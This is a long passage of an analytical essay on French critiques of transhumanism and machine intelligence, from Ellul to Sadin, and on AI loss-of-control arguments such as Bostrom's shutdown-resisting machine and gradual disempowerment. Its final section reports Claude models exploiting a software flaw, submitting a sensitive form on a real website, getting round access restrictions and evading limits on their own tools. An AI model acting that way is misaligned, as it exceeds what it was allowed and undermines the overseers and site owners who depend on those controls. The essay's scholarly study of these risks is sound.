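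Ferry's example of the two short men also supports Le Dévédec's argument better than his own. Ferry himself says that the men suffer because their society values height. In 2003 the American drug regulator approved growth hormone for healthy children who are very short. Years of injections typically add a few centimetres. If every family bought the treatment, the children would gain almost nothing relative to one another, and one of them would still be the shortest in the class. When an advantage depends on rank, changing how society treats people might solve the problem for everyone, which changing the people themselves cannot do.

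But many of the things transhumanists want to remove are not social in this way. Alzheimer's disease would be terrible even in a perfectly just society. Working on bodies also doesn't stop people from working on institutions, since the nineteenth-century reformers who built sewers also supported vaccination. Le Dévédec's argument therefore applies to some interventions, such as a pill that helps nurses get through double shifts, but not to others, such as a pill that prevents dementia.

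Le Dévédec's critique also has something in common with that of Ellul, who complained that technicians fit people to the system. But Le Dévédec's remedy is more politics, which Ellul thought had become an illusion.

### Testart and Rousseaux on choosing children

Jacques Testart was the biologist behind the first French test-tube baby, born in 1982. A few years later, he publicly gave up research that might lead to the selection of embryos. In *Au péril de l'humain* (2018), written with the journalist Agnès Rousseaux, he calls transhumanism the new name for eugenics. Gènéthique's *For Jacques Testart, transhumanism is a new form of eugenics* quotes him on how this eugenics arrives, saying that people first claimed a right to a child and are now beginning to claim "the right to a child of a certain quality".

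He has in mind preimplantation diagnosis, in which a clinic fertilises several eggs, tests the embryos and implants one with the genes the parents want. A witness at the Assemblée nationale's bioethics hearings made the same case. He argued that official texts prohibit the selection of persons, and that doctors get round this by selecting embryos before they count as persons. He called the result a benevolent and consensual eugenics. At present, the number of embryos is small because collecting eggs is unpleasant. If biologists learn to make eggs from other cells, parents could choose among hundreds of embryos.

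Ferry answers that the old eugenics eliminated the weak, while the new kind would repair the injustices of the genetic lottery. That describes gene editing, but clinics today mostly select embryos and discard those that fail the test, so his reply misses the practice that worries Testart. *Transhumanisme, un cauchemar annoncé*, a review of Testart and Rousseaux in Le Quotidien du Médecin, in turn wrongly attributes to Ferry the view that people will become nothing but algorithms, a view he rejects.

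Embryo selection also has a modest effect on traits that depend on thousands of genes. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 centimetres to a child's expected height. Predictions have improved since, but the gain still grows much more slowly than the number of embryos. The best of a hundred would exceed the average by only about 1.6 times as much as the best of ten.

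French experience suggests that one step does not inevitably lead to the next. Since 1994 the law has allowed genetic testing of embryos only for a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease, and in 2021 parliament refused to let clinics screen embryos routinely for abnormal numbers of chromosomes. In the United States, where the law is looser, parents can choose a child's sex, and companies sell predictions of height and intelligence. Testart's slippery slope is therefore real where the law does not set limits. That is a reason for regulation, which brings his position closer to Ferry's on this point.

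### Hottois's reply

The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) thought that most French critics treated transhumanism as a symptom, of fatigue or capitalism or disguised religion, without examining what its better theorists say. Deprez, in *Humain, transhumain*, reviews the book in which he did so, *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017), and sets out its reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

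1. Human beings have always been technical beings, "cyborgs by nature", and language is only one of their techniques.
2. They have no fixed nature that would tell them where to stop.
3. Freedom therefore includes the right to modify oneself.
4. Ethics requires people to fight suffering and death, and modifying the body is one means of doing so.
5. The border between repair and enhancement consequently loses its importance.

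Hottois's reply is the strongest in French because it addresses the critics' own arguments. Besnier thinks the wish to escape death reveals a hatred of the human condition, whereas Hottois sees it as the ordinary desire to go on living, pursued with better means. He speaks of "amortality" instead of immortality, since accidents would still kill people. He also denies that transhumanism is a utopia, because it aims at no final state. In his view, people will learn what kind of life is worth having partly by trying things out.

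Hottois did not start out as an opponent of Ellul, who wrote the preface to his book *Le signe et la technique* (1984). According to *Technics, Ethics, and the Question of Phenomenology*, Ellul used the preface to attack the phrase "technical culture" because it suggests that technique and classical thought can live in harmony. Like Ellul, the young Hottois refused to see technique as a mere instrument. He kept this conviction but later concluded from it that human beings cannot be victims of technique, because it is part of what they are.

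The first step proves less than he needs. The fact that people have always used tools shows that technology is human, but it doesn't show which technologies are good, just as the long history of war doesn't make war good. The third step covers only changes that adults make to themselves, not changes to their children.

Deprez raises a different objection, that a right not to enhance oneself is worth little if employers prefer people who have. Hottois saw the danger of a two-tier society and favoured a "technoprogressive" policy that would make enhancements available to all, but universal access does not help a person who wants to decline. Deprez adds that Hottois expected more technology to control the risks of technology, which is the self-augmentation Ellul described, but welcomed instead of feared. In a lecture on *La technoscience*, Hottois himself recalled the earlier philosopher Pierre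 Ducassé's judgement that anyone who assumes every problem has a technical solution has abandoned philosophy.

### An embryo edited to resist HIV

A second Chinese experiment tests the distinction between repair and enhancement. In 2016 researchers at Guangzhou Medical University tried to make human embryos resistant to HIV. BioEdge's *Chinese scientists modify human embryos in second experiment* reports that they collected 213 embryos that could not develop, edited 26 and succeeded in four. Callaway (2016), in *Second Chinese team reports gene editing in human embryos*, adds that the researchers destroyed the embryos after three days. The team was copying a natural mutation in the CCR5 gene, whose protein most strains of HIV use to enter cells. About one in a hundred people of northern European descent inherit two copies of the mutation and are highly resistant to infection.

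Disabling the CCR5 gene to protect someone from HIV is an enhancement if enhancement means going beyond what is normal for human beings, because nearly everyone has a working copy of the gene and can catch the virus. But it is a repair, like vaccination, if repair includes whatever doctors do against disease, and both definitions are reasonable. The edit also has a drawback, since people without the CCR5 protein are more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus.

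European law does not depend on whether such a change counts as therapy or enhancement. The Oviedo Convention, which France has ratified, permits changes to the human genome for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, provided that they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants. Making an embryo resistant to HIV would meet the first condition, as prevention, but fail the second. Correcting β-thalassaemia in an embryo would also fail the second, although nobody would call it an enhancement. The distinction may still help a health service decide what to pay for, but it doesn't determine whether either change is allowed.

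He Jiankui's attempt to make the same change shows which of the essayists' arguments apply to a real decision. The twins' parents wanted healthy children, so Besnier's diagnosis that people are tired of being human does not help us judge what happened. Hottois's right to modify oneself did not entitle He Jiankui to modify somebody else. Rey's worry about dependence does apply, because doctors may need to monitor the twins' health for the rest of their lives.

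Le Dévédec's argument fits this case best. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, and He Jiankui got round the ban by having other men take the blood tests. If the rules had let a clinic treat the father, it could have protected the children by washing his sperm, a routine procedure elsewhere. Changing the rules would therefore have served the family better than editing the embryos. Ferry's call for regulation also holds up, though the twins needed a rule against risky and heritable changes that a child can do without, and such a rule can be written without classifying resistance to HIV.

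## French criticism of the singularity and of machine intelligence

Luc Ferry defends much of transhumanism but dismisses the idea of conscious machines as a delusion. Most French critics of artificial intelligence agree, and they have tried to explain why so many people believe such machines are coming. Ellul had an explanation long before the singularity became a popular idea. He thought people had come to regard technique as sacred.

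### How technique became sacred

For Ellul, the sacred is whatever a society holds in awe and refuses to question. Earlier peoples often found it in nature, for example in a grove where cutting wood was forbidden. A forester who measures the grove for timber can weaken this reverence without arguing against it, because people start to see the grove as a quantity of oak. But Ellul believed that human beings cannot live without something sacred, so they transfer the feeling "onto the very thing that has destroyed its object". Azaïs (2025) quotes this passage in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* and bases his criticism of AI on it.

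Ellul mostly assumes that people need something sacred. It is also hard to tell whether people worship a machine or just find it useful. France has banned mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools since 2018, and the ban caused no great scandal, so phones at least are not beyond question. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the spread of AI made them more concerned than excited, and only a tenth said it made them more excited than concerned. A follower of Ellul could answer that people have always feared what they hold sacred. That is true of many religions, but if enthusiasm and fear both count as reverence, no survey could show that people do not revere AI.

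### The golden age of the year 2000

Ellul found plenty of reverence among scientists. At the end of *The Technological Society*, he discusses scientists' 1960 forecasts for the year 2000, published in *L'Express*, according to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018).

The scientists expected regular flights to the moon, synthetic food and the end of disease and famine. Electronic banks would hold all knowledge and send it straight into people's nervous systems, so nobody would need to study. Ellul spends less time on whether any of this would work than on how governments would bring it about. He asks what would become of the farmers whom synthetic food put out of work, and who would make everyone submit to constant medical checks. He sees only one answer, a worldwide dictatorship, and marvels at the "incredible naiveté" of scientists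 who have not noticed. He also complains that they hope to make human nature nobler and more harmonious but have no idea what these words mean.

By 2000 nobody had been to the moon for twenty-seven years, and farmers still grew the world's food. The forecast about electronic banks came closest, since the web holds a great deal of knowledge, but people still have to read it. Ellul's complaint about the words has held up better than the forecasts or his own prediction of dictatorship, because anyone who promises that machines will make people wiser still has to say what "wiser" means and who will decide.

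Ellul was just as impatient with frightening visions of the future. In *The Technological System*, he rejects Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, in which a computer rules a city, as a "mythological picture" that will never come true. He thought such films reassured people, because real offices and motorways look nothing like Alphaville and so audiences accept them. But a film can also have the opposite effect. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a boy breaks into a military computer, and asked his generals whether that could happen. They told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and the next year he signed a directive on computer security.

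### What computers lack

Ellul's fullest discussion of machine intelligence is in *The Technological Bluff*, the English translation of his 1988 book. He replies there to views that Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer, had set out in *Le Monde* in 1984. According to Ellul, Simon regarded discovery as a laborious search through known facts and models, and intuition as the rapid recognition of a familiar pattern, and thought computers could do both. Simon also thought computers could simulate emotions if programmers gave them symbols corresponding to what the nervous system receives. He concluded that a computer that knew French as well as Proust and had comparable experiences to draw on might write a Proust novel.

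Ellul's reply goes roughly like this:

1. Human thought grows out of a life. People remember joys and failures, look ahead with hope or fear, and get ideas from dreams or from someone they pass in the street.
2. A computer is not alive and has none of this.
3. It can therefore imitate some operations of thought, but it does not think.
4. So it cannot do anything that requires imagination, spontaneity or a grasp of a whole situation. It cannot produce art or write what Proust wrote about the madeleine.

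He compares grasping a whole situation to music, in which five notes tapped out separately do not make a phrase. He also observes that Proust *decided* to write his novel, and doubts that a computer could make such a decision. But he concedes that once people have posed a problem and broken it down into simple questions, machines "do much better than any of us".

The fourth step does not follow from the third. Ellul describes where human thoughts come from and concludes that nothing else could produce similar results. But a chemist can make vanillin, the main flavour of vanilla, without an orchid. The way to find out whether a computer can write a good page about a cake is to read the page.

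### The singularity as a distraction

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a computer scientist who works on AI and chaired the ethics committee of France's national research centre. In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia (2017) defends his field against those who predict a singularity. Believers in the singularity often cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia objects that this is only a trend, which may stop, and that faster chips would not give a machine aims of its own. He compares the technology companies that spread the story to firefighters who start fires, because they build the machines, warn that the machines may escape human control, and offer to deal with the danger.

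In an interview with La Réserve Magazine, *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, Ganascia says the realistic danger is political. He contrasts democratic states, which have territories and strict rules, with the digital world, which gives power to "forces that have no need to account for their actions". He also denies that technology is in any way deterministic, which separates him sharply from Ellul.

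The philosopher Anne Alombert, a former member of France's national digital council, draws on Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (Alombert, 2025), she recalls that Simondon called the robot a mythical figure. People credit it with a soul and a separate existence, he said, although they design, build and use it. In a 1980 lecture on the same theme, Canguilhem, who had supervised Simondon's thesis, said that phrases such as "artificial brain" had started as useful scientific models and become propaganda that hid decision-makers behind an anonymous machine. Telling a customer that "the algorithm" has refused her loan, for example, hides the fact that somebody at the bank chose the algorithm and set its threshold.

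Azaïs returns to Ellul, who thought that the technical system as a whole was already out of control. In the singularity story, Azaïs argues, this loss of control lies in the future and an imaginary creature is to blame. People waiting for robots to rebel then fail to notice how far they already live by technical rules. Azaïs finds this story in the open letter of March 2023, which asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might replace it.

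In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether news about AI causing a catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read such news worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments could not reproduce the effect of years of headlines, and legislators with limited time might still prioritize the wrong problem. But critics can no longer assume that fear of catastrophe makes people less concerned about those harms.

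### What people would lose

Éric Sadin acknowledged his debt to Ellul in the title of *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle* (2018). It adapts the title of Ellul's first book on technique, *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("technique, or what is at stake in the century"), replacing "technique" with "artificial intelligence". Sadin argued that computers had begun to tell people what is true and what they should do. In *Le désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), he attacks the systems that write and draw. According to the notice for that book from its publisher, L'Échappée, he organised a "counter-summit" in Paris in February 2025, while France was hosting a world summit on AI.

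Sadin (2026) opens *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish translation of his book, with a fable. Nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders and competing with one another. One morning some of them announce a device that will produce the songs on request. Nearly all the others adopt it at once, delighted to have time for other things, which are never identified. Sadin thinks people did the same when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He traces their readiness back two centuries, to factories that took away workers' skills and consumer goods that later made up for the loss. He says that when most people give up a faculty, they lose it for good, and only a few determined individuals and groups keep it.

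Chess is a counterexample. It has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, because people play it for pleasure and not to obtain good moves. Music is a similar case. Sadin told Libération (2025) that AI songs were flooding sites such as Spotify. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, October 2026) reports that such songs make up more than half of the company's uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of what people play, partly because Deezer does not recommend them. Sadin's warning that crowds of pupils have stopped writing for themselves is harder to answer, because children who never learn to write an argument, unlike adults who give up chess, don't know what they are losing.

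Alombert compares the loss to one that Plato described. In the *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian god offers writing to a king as a remedy for forgetfulness, and the king replies that people who rely on it will stop using their memories. Plato's word for writing, *pharmakon*, means both remedy and poison, and the philosopher Bernard Stiegler applied it to technology in general. Alombert adds that people who let a machine write for them hand over expression as well as memory. She fears that everyone's writing will become alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found some support for this in 2024. Readers rated short stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled one another more.

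Unlike Ellul, Alombert thinks people can keep technology's benefits and reduce its harms. She blames the harms on the companies that own the systems and on their business models, and offers Wikipedia as an example of software that helps people argue with, check and correct one another.

For Azaïs, the main danger is that people will start to act like machines. AI researchers break an activity into tasks that a computer can process, and people then adapt to those tasks, like job applicants who fill their CVs with the words that screening software looks for. *Normativity and Productivism* (Seron and Fynes, 2026) applies Ellul's ideas to programs that translate sign language. Signers use gaze, facial expression and rhythm as well as their hands. The paper argues that if a program recognises only standard gestures, deaf people will sign more plainly so that it can recognise their signs, and hearing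 people will feel excused from learning to sign.

Their fear about plainer signing depends on the program working badly. A better program would weaken that part of Azaïs's argument, because signers would feel less pressure to simplify, but it would strengthen another part by giving hearing people an even better excuse.

### Predictions that have failed

These authors often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. They predict that machines will never do certain things, they say that a machine which does them still does not think, and they say that talk of superintelligence serves somebody's interests. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

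Some of the predictions failed long ago. In a footnote to his 1988 book, Ellul asked how computers could ever read handwriting, since everyone forms letters differently. By the late 1990s, American banks were reading millions of cheques with software that the French engineer Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed. In another footnote, Ellul wrote that computers could produce only limited translations, which a human translator had to review. People now read unreviewed machine translations every day.

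Alombert and Sadin made a more ambitious prediction, that language models cannot produce anything really new. Because a model calculates which words are likely to come next, both conclude that it returns an average of past writing and removes whatever is original. Sadin says that it picks the word that has most often followed the previous one. But a model takes account of all the preceding text, even if nobody has written that text before. If someone asks for the sum of 48,317 and 29,586, the most probable continuation is 77,903, whether or not anyone has written that sum down. Companies also train models on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the methods that lead to correct ones, even if those methods are rare in past writing.

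Results in mathematics have since refuted the prediction. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to another famous conjecture, which someone had found with the AI model Fable. He thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026). Alombert defines a real invention as one that departs from habit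 and majority opinion, and the disproof of an eighty-year-old conjecture meets that definition.

Results in professional work are less clear. Azaïs wrote that language models seemed at first glance to be gadgets without a clear technical function, and that description no longer fits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1 per cent on a test that grades code by whether a project's maintainer would accept it. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its staff on any of them (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

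That last weakness resembles Ellul's point about grasping a whole situation, so he was partly right about current machines. He was wrong to call computers "paralyzed" in practical matters. His remark that people choose the problems has held up fairly well. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that one model produced hundreds of papers after the company gave it about 4,000 problems.

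The predictions about art are harder to judge. Ganascia says that machines will not write great novels. No machine-written novel has the standing of Proust's, but critics can take decades to agree on what is great. Ellul's claim that computers have no place in art looks much too strong. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave ordinary readers poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, and on average they rated the imitations higher. The result may reflect the readers as much as the poems, but it does show that people can take lines for an expression of feeling even when no feeling produced them.

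### Performance and thought

None of these results shows that the machines think. Ellul wrote that a computer is not intelligent because it can only simulate intelligence. This reasoning works for a storm, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but not for addition, since a simulated addition is still an addition. The two sides disagree about whether thought is more like a storm or addition, and a correct proof is compatible with both answers.

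Evidence can help if "thought" means a general grasp of a subject, because someone with that grasp should not fail when a question changes slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. This suggests that their grasp is still uneven, and better scores would be evidence that they think in this sense.

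Ellul thought that fear, desire and a living body were part of thinking. No exam can test whether a model feels fear, because a model trained on human writing will write convincingly about fear either way. To support his view, Ellul needed to argue that only a living thing can think, but he mostly assumes it.

For some purposes, such as checking the calculations for a bridge, it does not matter whether a program thinks. But a widow who learns that a machine wrote her friend's letter of condolence has lost something, even if the friend would have chosen the same words. Alombert's concern for expression applies to cases like this, even when the machine writes well.

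### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

The claim about interests can mean that companies profit from such talk, that they spread it because they profit from it, or that what they say is false. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Companies could plausibly profit, since investors pay more for a share in a technology that may change everything. Ganascia's comparison with firefighters also fits some of their actions. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law.

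Other facts fit this argument less well. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, decades before any of these companies existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, while LeCun, then a senior scientist at Meta, ridiculed the fear of extinction. Azaïs accepts that leading researchers are sincere but thinks this makes little difference. In 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign fund that opposed American politicians who wanted strict rules for AI. If public fear were simply good for business, the industry would have less reason to fight politicians who act on it.

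Private records would be better evidence of motive. Historians learned what tobacco companies privately thought about cancer when American courts made the companies release their internal papers. Similar papers from AI companies might show that executives told regulators superintelligence was near while planning as if it was not. They might equally show that executives believed what they said. Neither discovery would settle whether superintelligence is near.

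Critics of artificial intelligence have something to sell too. In À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, the reviewer of Sadin's book describes searching a bookshop's website for "artificial intelligence" and finding 750 titles. He admits that he has added to the chatter himself.

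## Autonomous technique compared with AI that escapes control

Azaïs believes that society lost control of technology long ago, while the open letter of March 2023 warned that this might happen soon. Both could be right, because "out of control" has at least three meanings in this debate.

### What escapes, and from whom

For Ellul, a whole society is out of control. People everywhere adopt the most efficient method, and together their choices take society in a direction nobody decided on. Ellul did not think that engineers had taken over from politicians. The philosopher Nolen Gertz explained in Commonweal in 2023 that politicians depend on technicians for advice, but few technicians want political power.

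Dupuy is concerned with engineers who deliberately start a process they cannot predict. Dupuy and Grinbaum build on a passage in which Arendt says that scientists now set off new processes in nature, some of them irreversible, as well as observing it. She mentions a scientist who described basic research as what he was doing when he did not know what he was doing.

Writers on AI risk usually fear that one particular system will escape human control. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, finds this fear as early as 1949, when Norbert Wiener wrote of learning machines that "the genii in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle". Its best-known exponents today are Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Bostrom imagines a machine that turns the whole planet into a paperclip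 factory because its makers told it to produce as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating anyone, a capable enough machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could then make no more paperclips.

| | Ellul | Dupuy | Bostrom and CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What escapes? | The growth of methods throughout society | A process that engineers started | A particular AI system |
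| When? | Since the rise of modern technique, around 1800 | When the process leaves the laboratory | In the future, once AI is capable enough |
| How? | People keep choosing the more efficient method | Engineers build things whose behaviour they cannot foresee | The system pursues an unintended end and resists correction |
| Can anyone switch it off? | No, because it is not a machine | Perhaps, but only before release | Yes, until the system can prevent it |
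| What is the remedy? | Enough people see what is happening and refuse | People limit themselves and keep reassessing what they have started | Developers specify goals carefully and confine the system |

### Heystee's argument that the danger is already here

B. W. D. Heystee, of Memorial University in Canada, calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is "no obvious possibility" of bringing it back under them. He goes through Ellul's six characteristics of technique and concludes that modern society already fits this description. On his account, Bostrom and CAIS make three mistakes:

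1. They expect an identifiable machine, which someone could confine or reprogram. But technique is a way of organising nearly everything, so there is nothing to switch off.
2. They assume that people can still choose the direction of AI research. But each development follows from earlier ones, and calls for a pause have little effect.
3. They place the danger in the future, although people already live by ends that they did not freely choose.

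The claim about free choice is unfair to CAIS. Its 2023 report on catastrophic risks has a chapter on how competition may lead armies and companies to hand too much over to AI and neglect safety. Heystee even cites that chapter as support for Ellul's idea of automatism. CAIS thus agrees that competition limits what developers can choose, but thinks that rules and international agreements could relax those limits. Heystee's evidence that they cannot is thin, because he relies on Ellul's false claim that nuclear energy had to come after the bomb.

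Gertz makes a better argument about choice. Many researchers hope to make AI follow human values, but Gertz says that people built AI because they already valued efficiency above everything else. If he is right, a machine that followed those values would only give people more of what Ellul complained about. But people also value other things, sometimes enough to make large sacrifices for them. Gertz's article opens with an example, the Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI.

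Heystee claims that the danger has already arrived because society is out of control, with its members pursuing efficiency instead of ends they have chosen. This confuses being undirected with acting against people. Nobody can control how English changes, for example, yet the language does not threaten the people who speak it. Ellul's followers need separate evidence that the pursuit of efficiency harms people. They have some, such as the French housing estates that were cheap to build and miserable to live in, but whether it does harm varies from case to case.

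Heystee declines to call technique "rogue" because a rogue machine would frustrate people, whereas people in a technical society learn to want what it offers. But Bostrom and CAIS fear a rogue machine, so an unsteered society cannot be the future they describe. Heystee also accepts that a rogue AI could threaten human existence, and he leaves it to experts to judge how likely this is. His remaining worry is that warnings about the future may hide present problems. That is reasonable, although Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on readers of alarming news.

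A society that nobody steers and a machine that resists correction also need different remedies. The society needs better ways for people to decide things together. Perfectly obedient machines would not help, because people would use them to do the same things faster. A single badly tested machine that resists correction, however, may seriously harm even a well-governed country.

The two also differ in how much people could lose. Gertz, following Ellul, observes that machines run only as long as people maintain them. A technical society therefore needs living people, and even a very unfree society can change, as the Soviet Union did. An AI system that could maintain itself might not need people, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

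Still, Ellul's problem may be a cause of Bostrom's. A company that fears its rivals has a strong motive to release a system before testing it properly. In that case, a treaty that slowed the race would help with both problems.

### Machine learning and the surprised engineer

Dupuy claimed that engineers would one day build things in order to be surprised by them. Machine learning fits this claim much better than the cases he chose, which gave it little support. To make a language model, engineers choose the structure of a network, a large body of text and a measure of success. A program then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to improve the model's score. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Its makers know every number in it but have to run it to find out what it does, as von Neumann expected of complex machines.

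The engineers welcome only some surprises, however. They are pleased when a model turns out to translate a language that they hardly thought about, and alarmed when it threatens a customer, but the same training can produce both. People use machine learning because they cannot write down exact rules for translating or recognising a face, and this also makes it hard to rule out bad behaviour in advance. Dupuy said that people would lose control "by design", but it would be more accurate to say that they accept some loss of control to gain abilities that they don't know how to specify.

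His argument also depends on something that keeps changing after it leaves the laboratory. A small example is Sydney, the moody and even hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney thus spread without anyone planning it. But it has done little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it, so the engineers have not lost control of it in any serious sense.

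### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and his colleagues mention Sydney in the course of the argument within AI risk that comes closest to Ellul's. They think that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions even if no AI system rebelled and each one did what its owner asked. They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

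1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with human wants today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they are also indispensable, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, people will lose influence of both kinds.
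4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The institutions affect one another, so trouble spreads. Companies that grow rich from AI, for instance, can use the money to influence laws.
6. If all the institutions drift away from human wants together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

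The second step contains the most original idea, that people have influence because others need them. Workers have long received about 60 per cent of American national income, and their spending guides what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and his colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a warning, since governments tend to listen less to citizens whose taxes they do not depend on.

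An obvious remedy would be to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and his colleagues call this shifting the burden. It resembles Ellul's self-augmentation, in which each solution creates the next problem.

They also share Ellul's view that nobody needs to intend the result. Managers, ministers and customers each do what seems sensible, and those who hold out lose to those who do not. They quote an article in which Morgan MacInnes and others write that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This closely resembles Ellul's idea of automatism, but it attributes the pressure to rivalry, which governments can sometimes reduce.

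The two accounts contradict each other about history. Ellul thought that people had lost control by 1954, whereas Kulveit and his colleagues think that earlier machines left people indispensable, which kept institutions tied to human needs. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that the machine will run without people, whereas Ellul feared that people would become parts of it.

The Hollywood writers' strike supports their point that being needed gives people power. After almost five months, the studios accepted limits on AI, including a rule that they may not require a writer to use it, because they could not go on indefinitely without new scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, another strike would put less pressure on the studios.

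Retired people are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries are careful about pensions because the old vote in large numbers. Norway has grown rich on oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Deliberate control can therefore survive when people are less needed, at least where it was already strong. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that pensioners are protected partly by workers who expect to retire, and that most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes. The evidence does not settle the matter, because no country has tried to remain a democracy when hardly anybody's work is needed.

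*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point, the assumption that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A war, a financial crash, a political revolt or a government that saw the danger in time might interrupt that progress.

Kulveit and his colleagues think people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how many important company decisions AI makes, taxing the revenue from AI, and restricting what AI systems may own. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They also suggest AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests at machine speed, which Ellul would have seen as one more technique for a problem that technique had caused. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly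 places much of the work "downstream", in managing how society takes up AI and in meeting people's basic needs. Ellul would have called this compensation, because it doesn't address the source of the damage.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Ellul's concept of self-augmentation may look like an early description of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do AI research to produce better AI systems. Heystee connects self-augmentation to AI in general. He says that engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could handle, not out of curiosity or for money. That is partly true, but companies have also spent heavily on AI because they expect large profits from it.

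Self-augmentation needs a new problem at every step, whereas each step of recursive self-improvement produces a system that is better at research. The speed of recursive self-improvement then depends on whether improvements become easier or harder to find.

If AI research takes twelve months to double in speed, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, which add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. On paper, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, though shortages of chips or electricity would end the process well before that. If the easy ideas run out and each doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the last, the times are 12, 15 and 18.75 months, and progress slows. Ellul's geometric growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, lies between these cases. His theory gives no reason to expect the explosive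 case, and his argument does not depend on it, since he thought steady growth was enough to put technique beyond anyone's control.

Recursive self-improvement would also be easier to find and stop than self-augmentation. It would take place in a few companies with enormous data centres, which inspectors could visit. Self-augmentation goes on in every field, from policing to sewage, so nobody could inspect it or close it down.

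Researchers disagree about how near it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the possibility seriously but criticise how researchers measure it. Most tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved at these very quickly, as its recent mathematical proofs show. Much research can't be checked this way, because it requires someone to judge which questions are worth asking and whether a result matters. When Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. These were early trials, and the group plans to repeat them with better models.

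### Claude on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports incidents against which all three meanings of "out of control" can be tested. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. They also got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic describes the effects as minimal.

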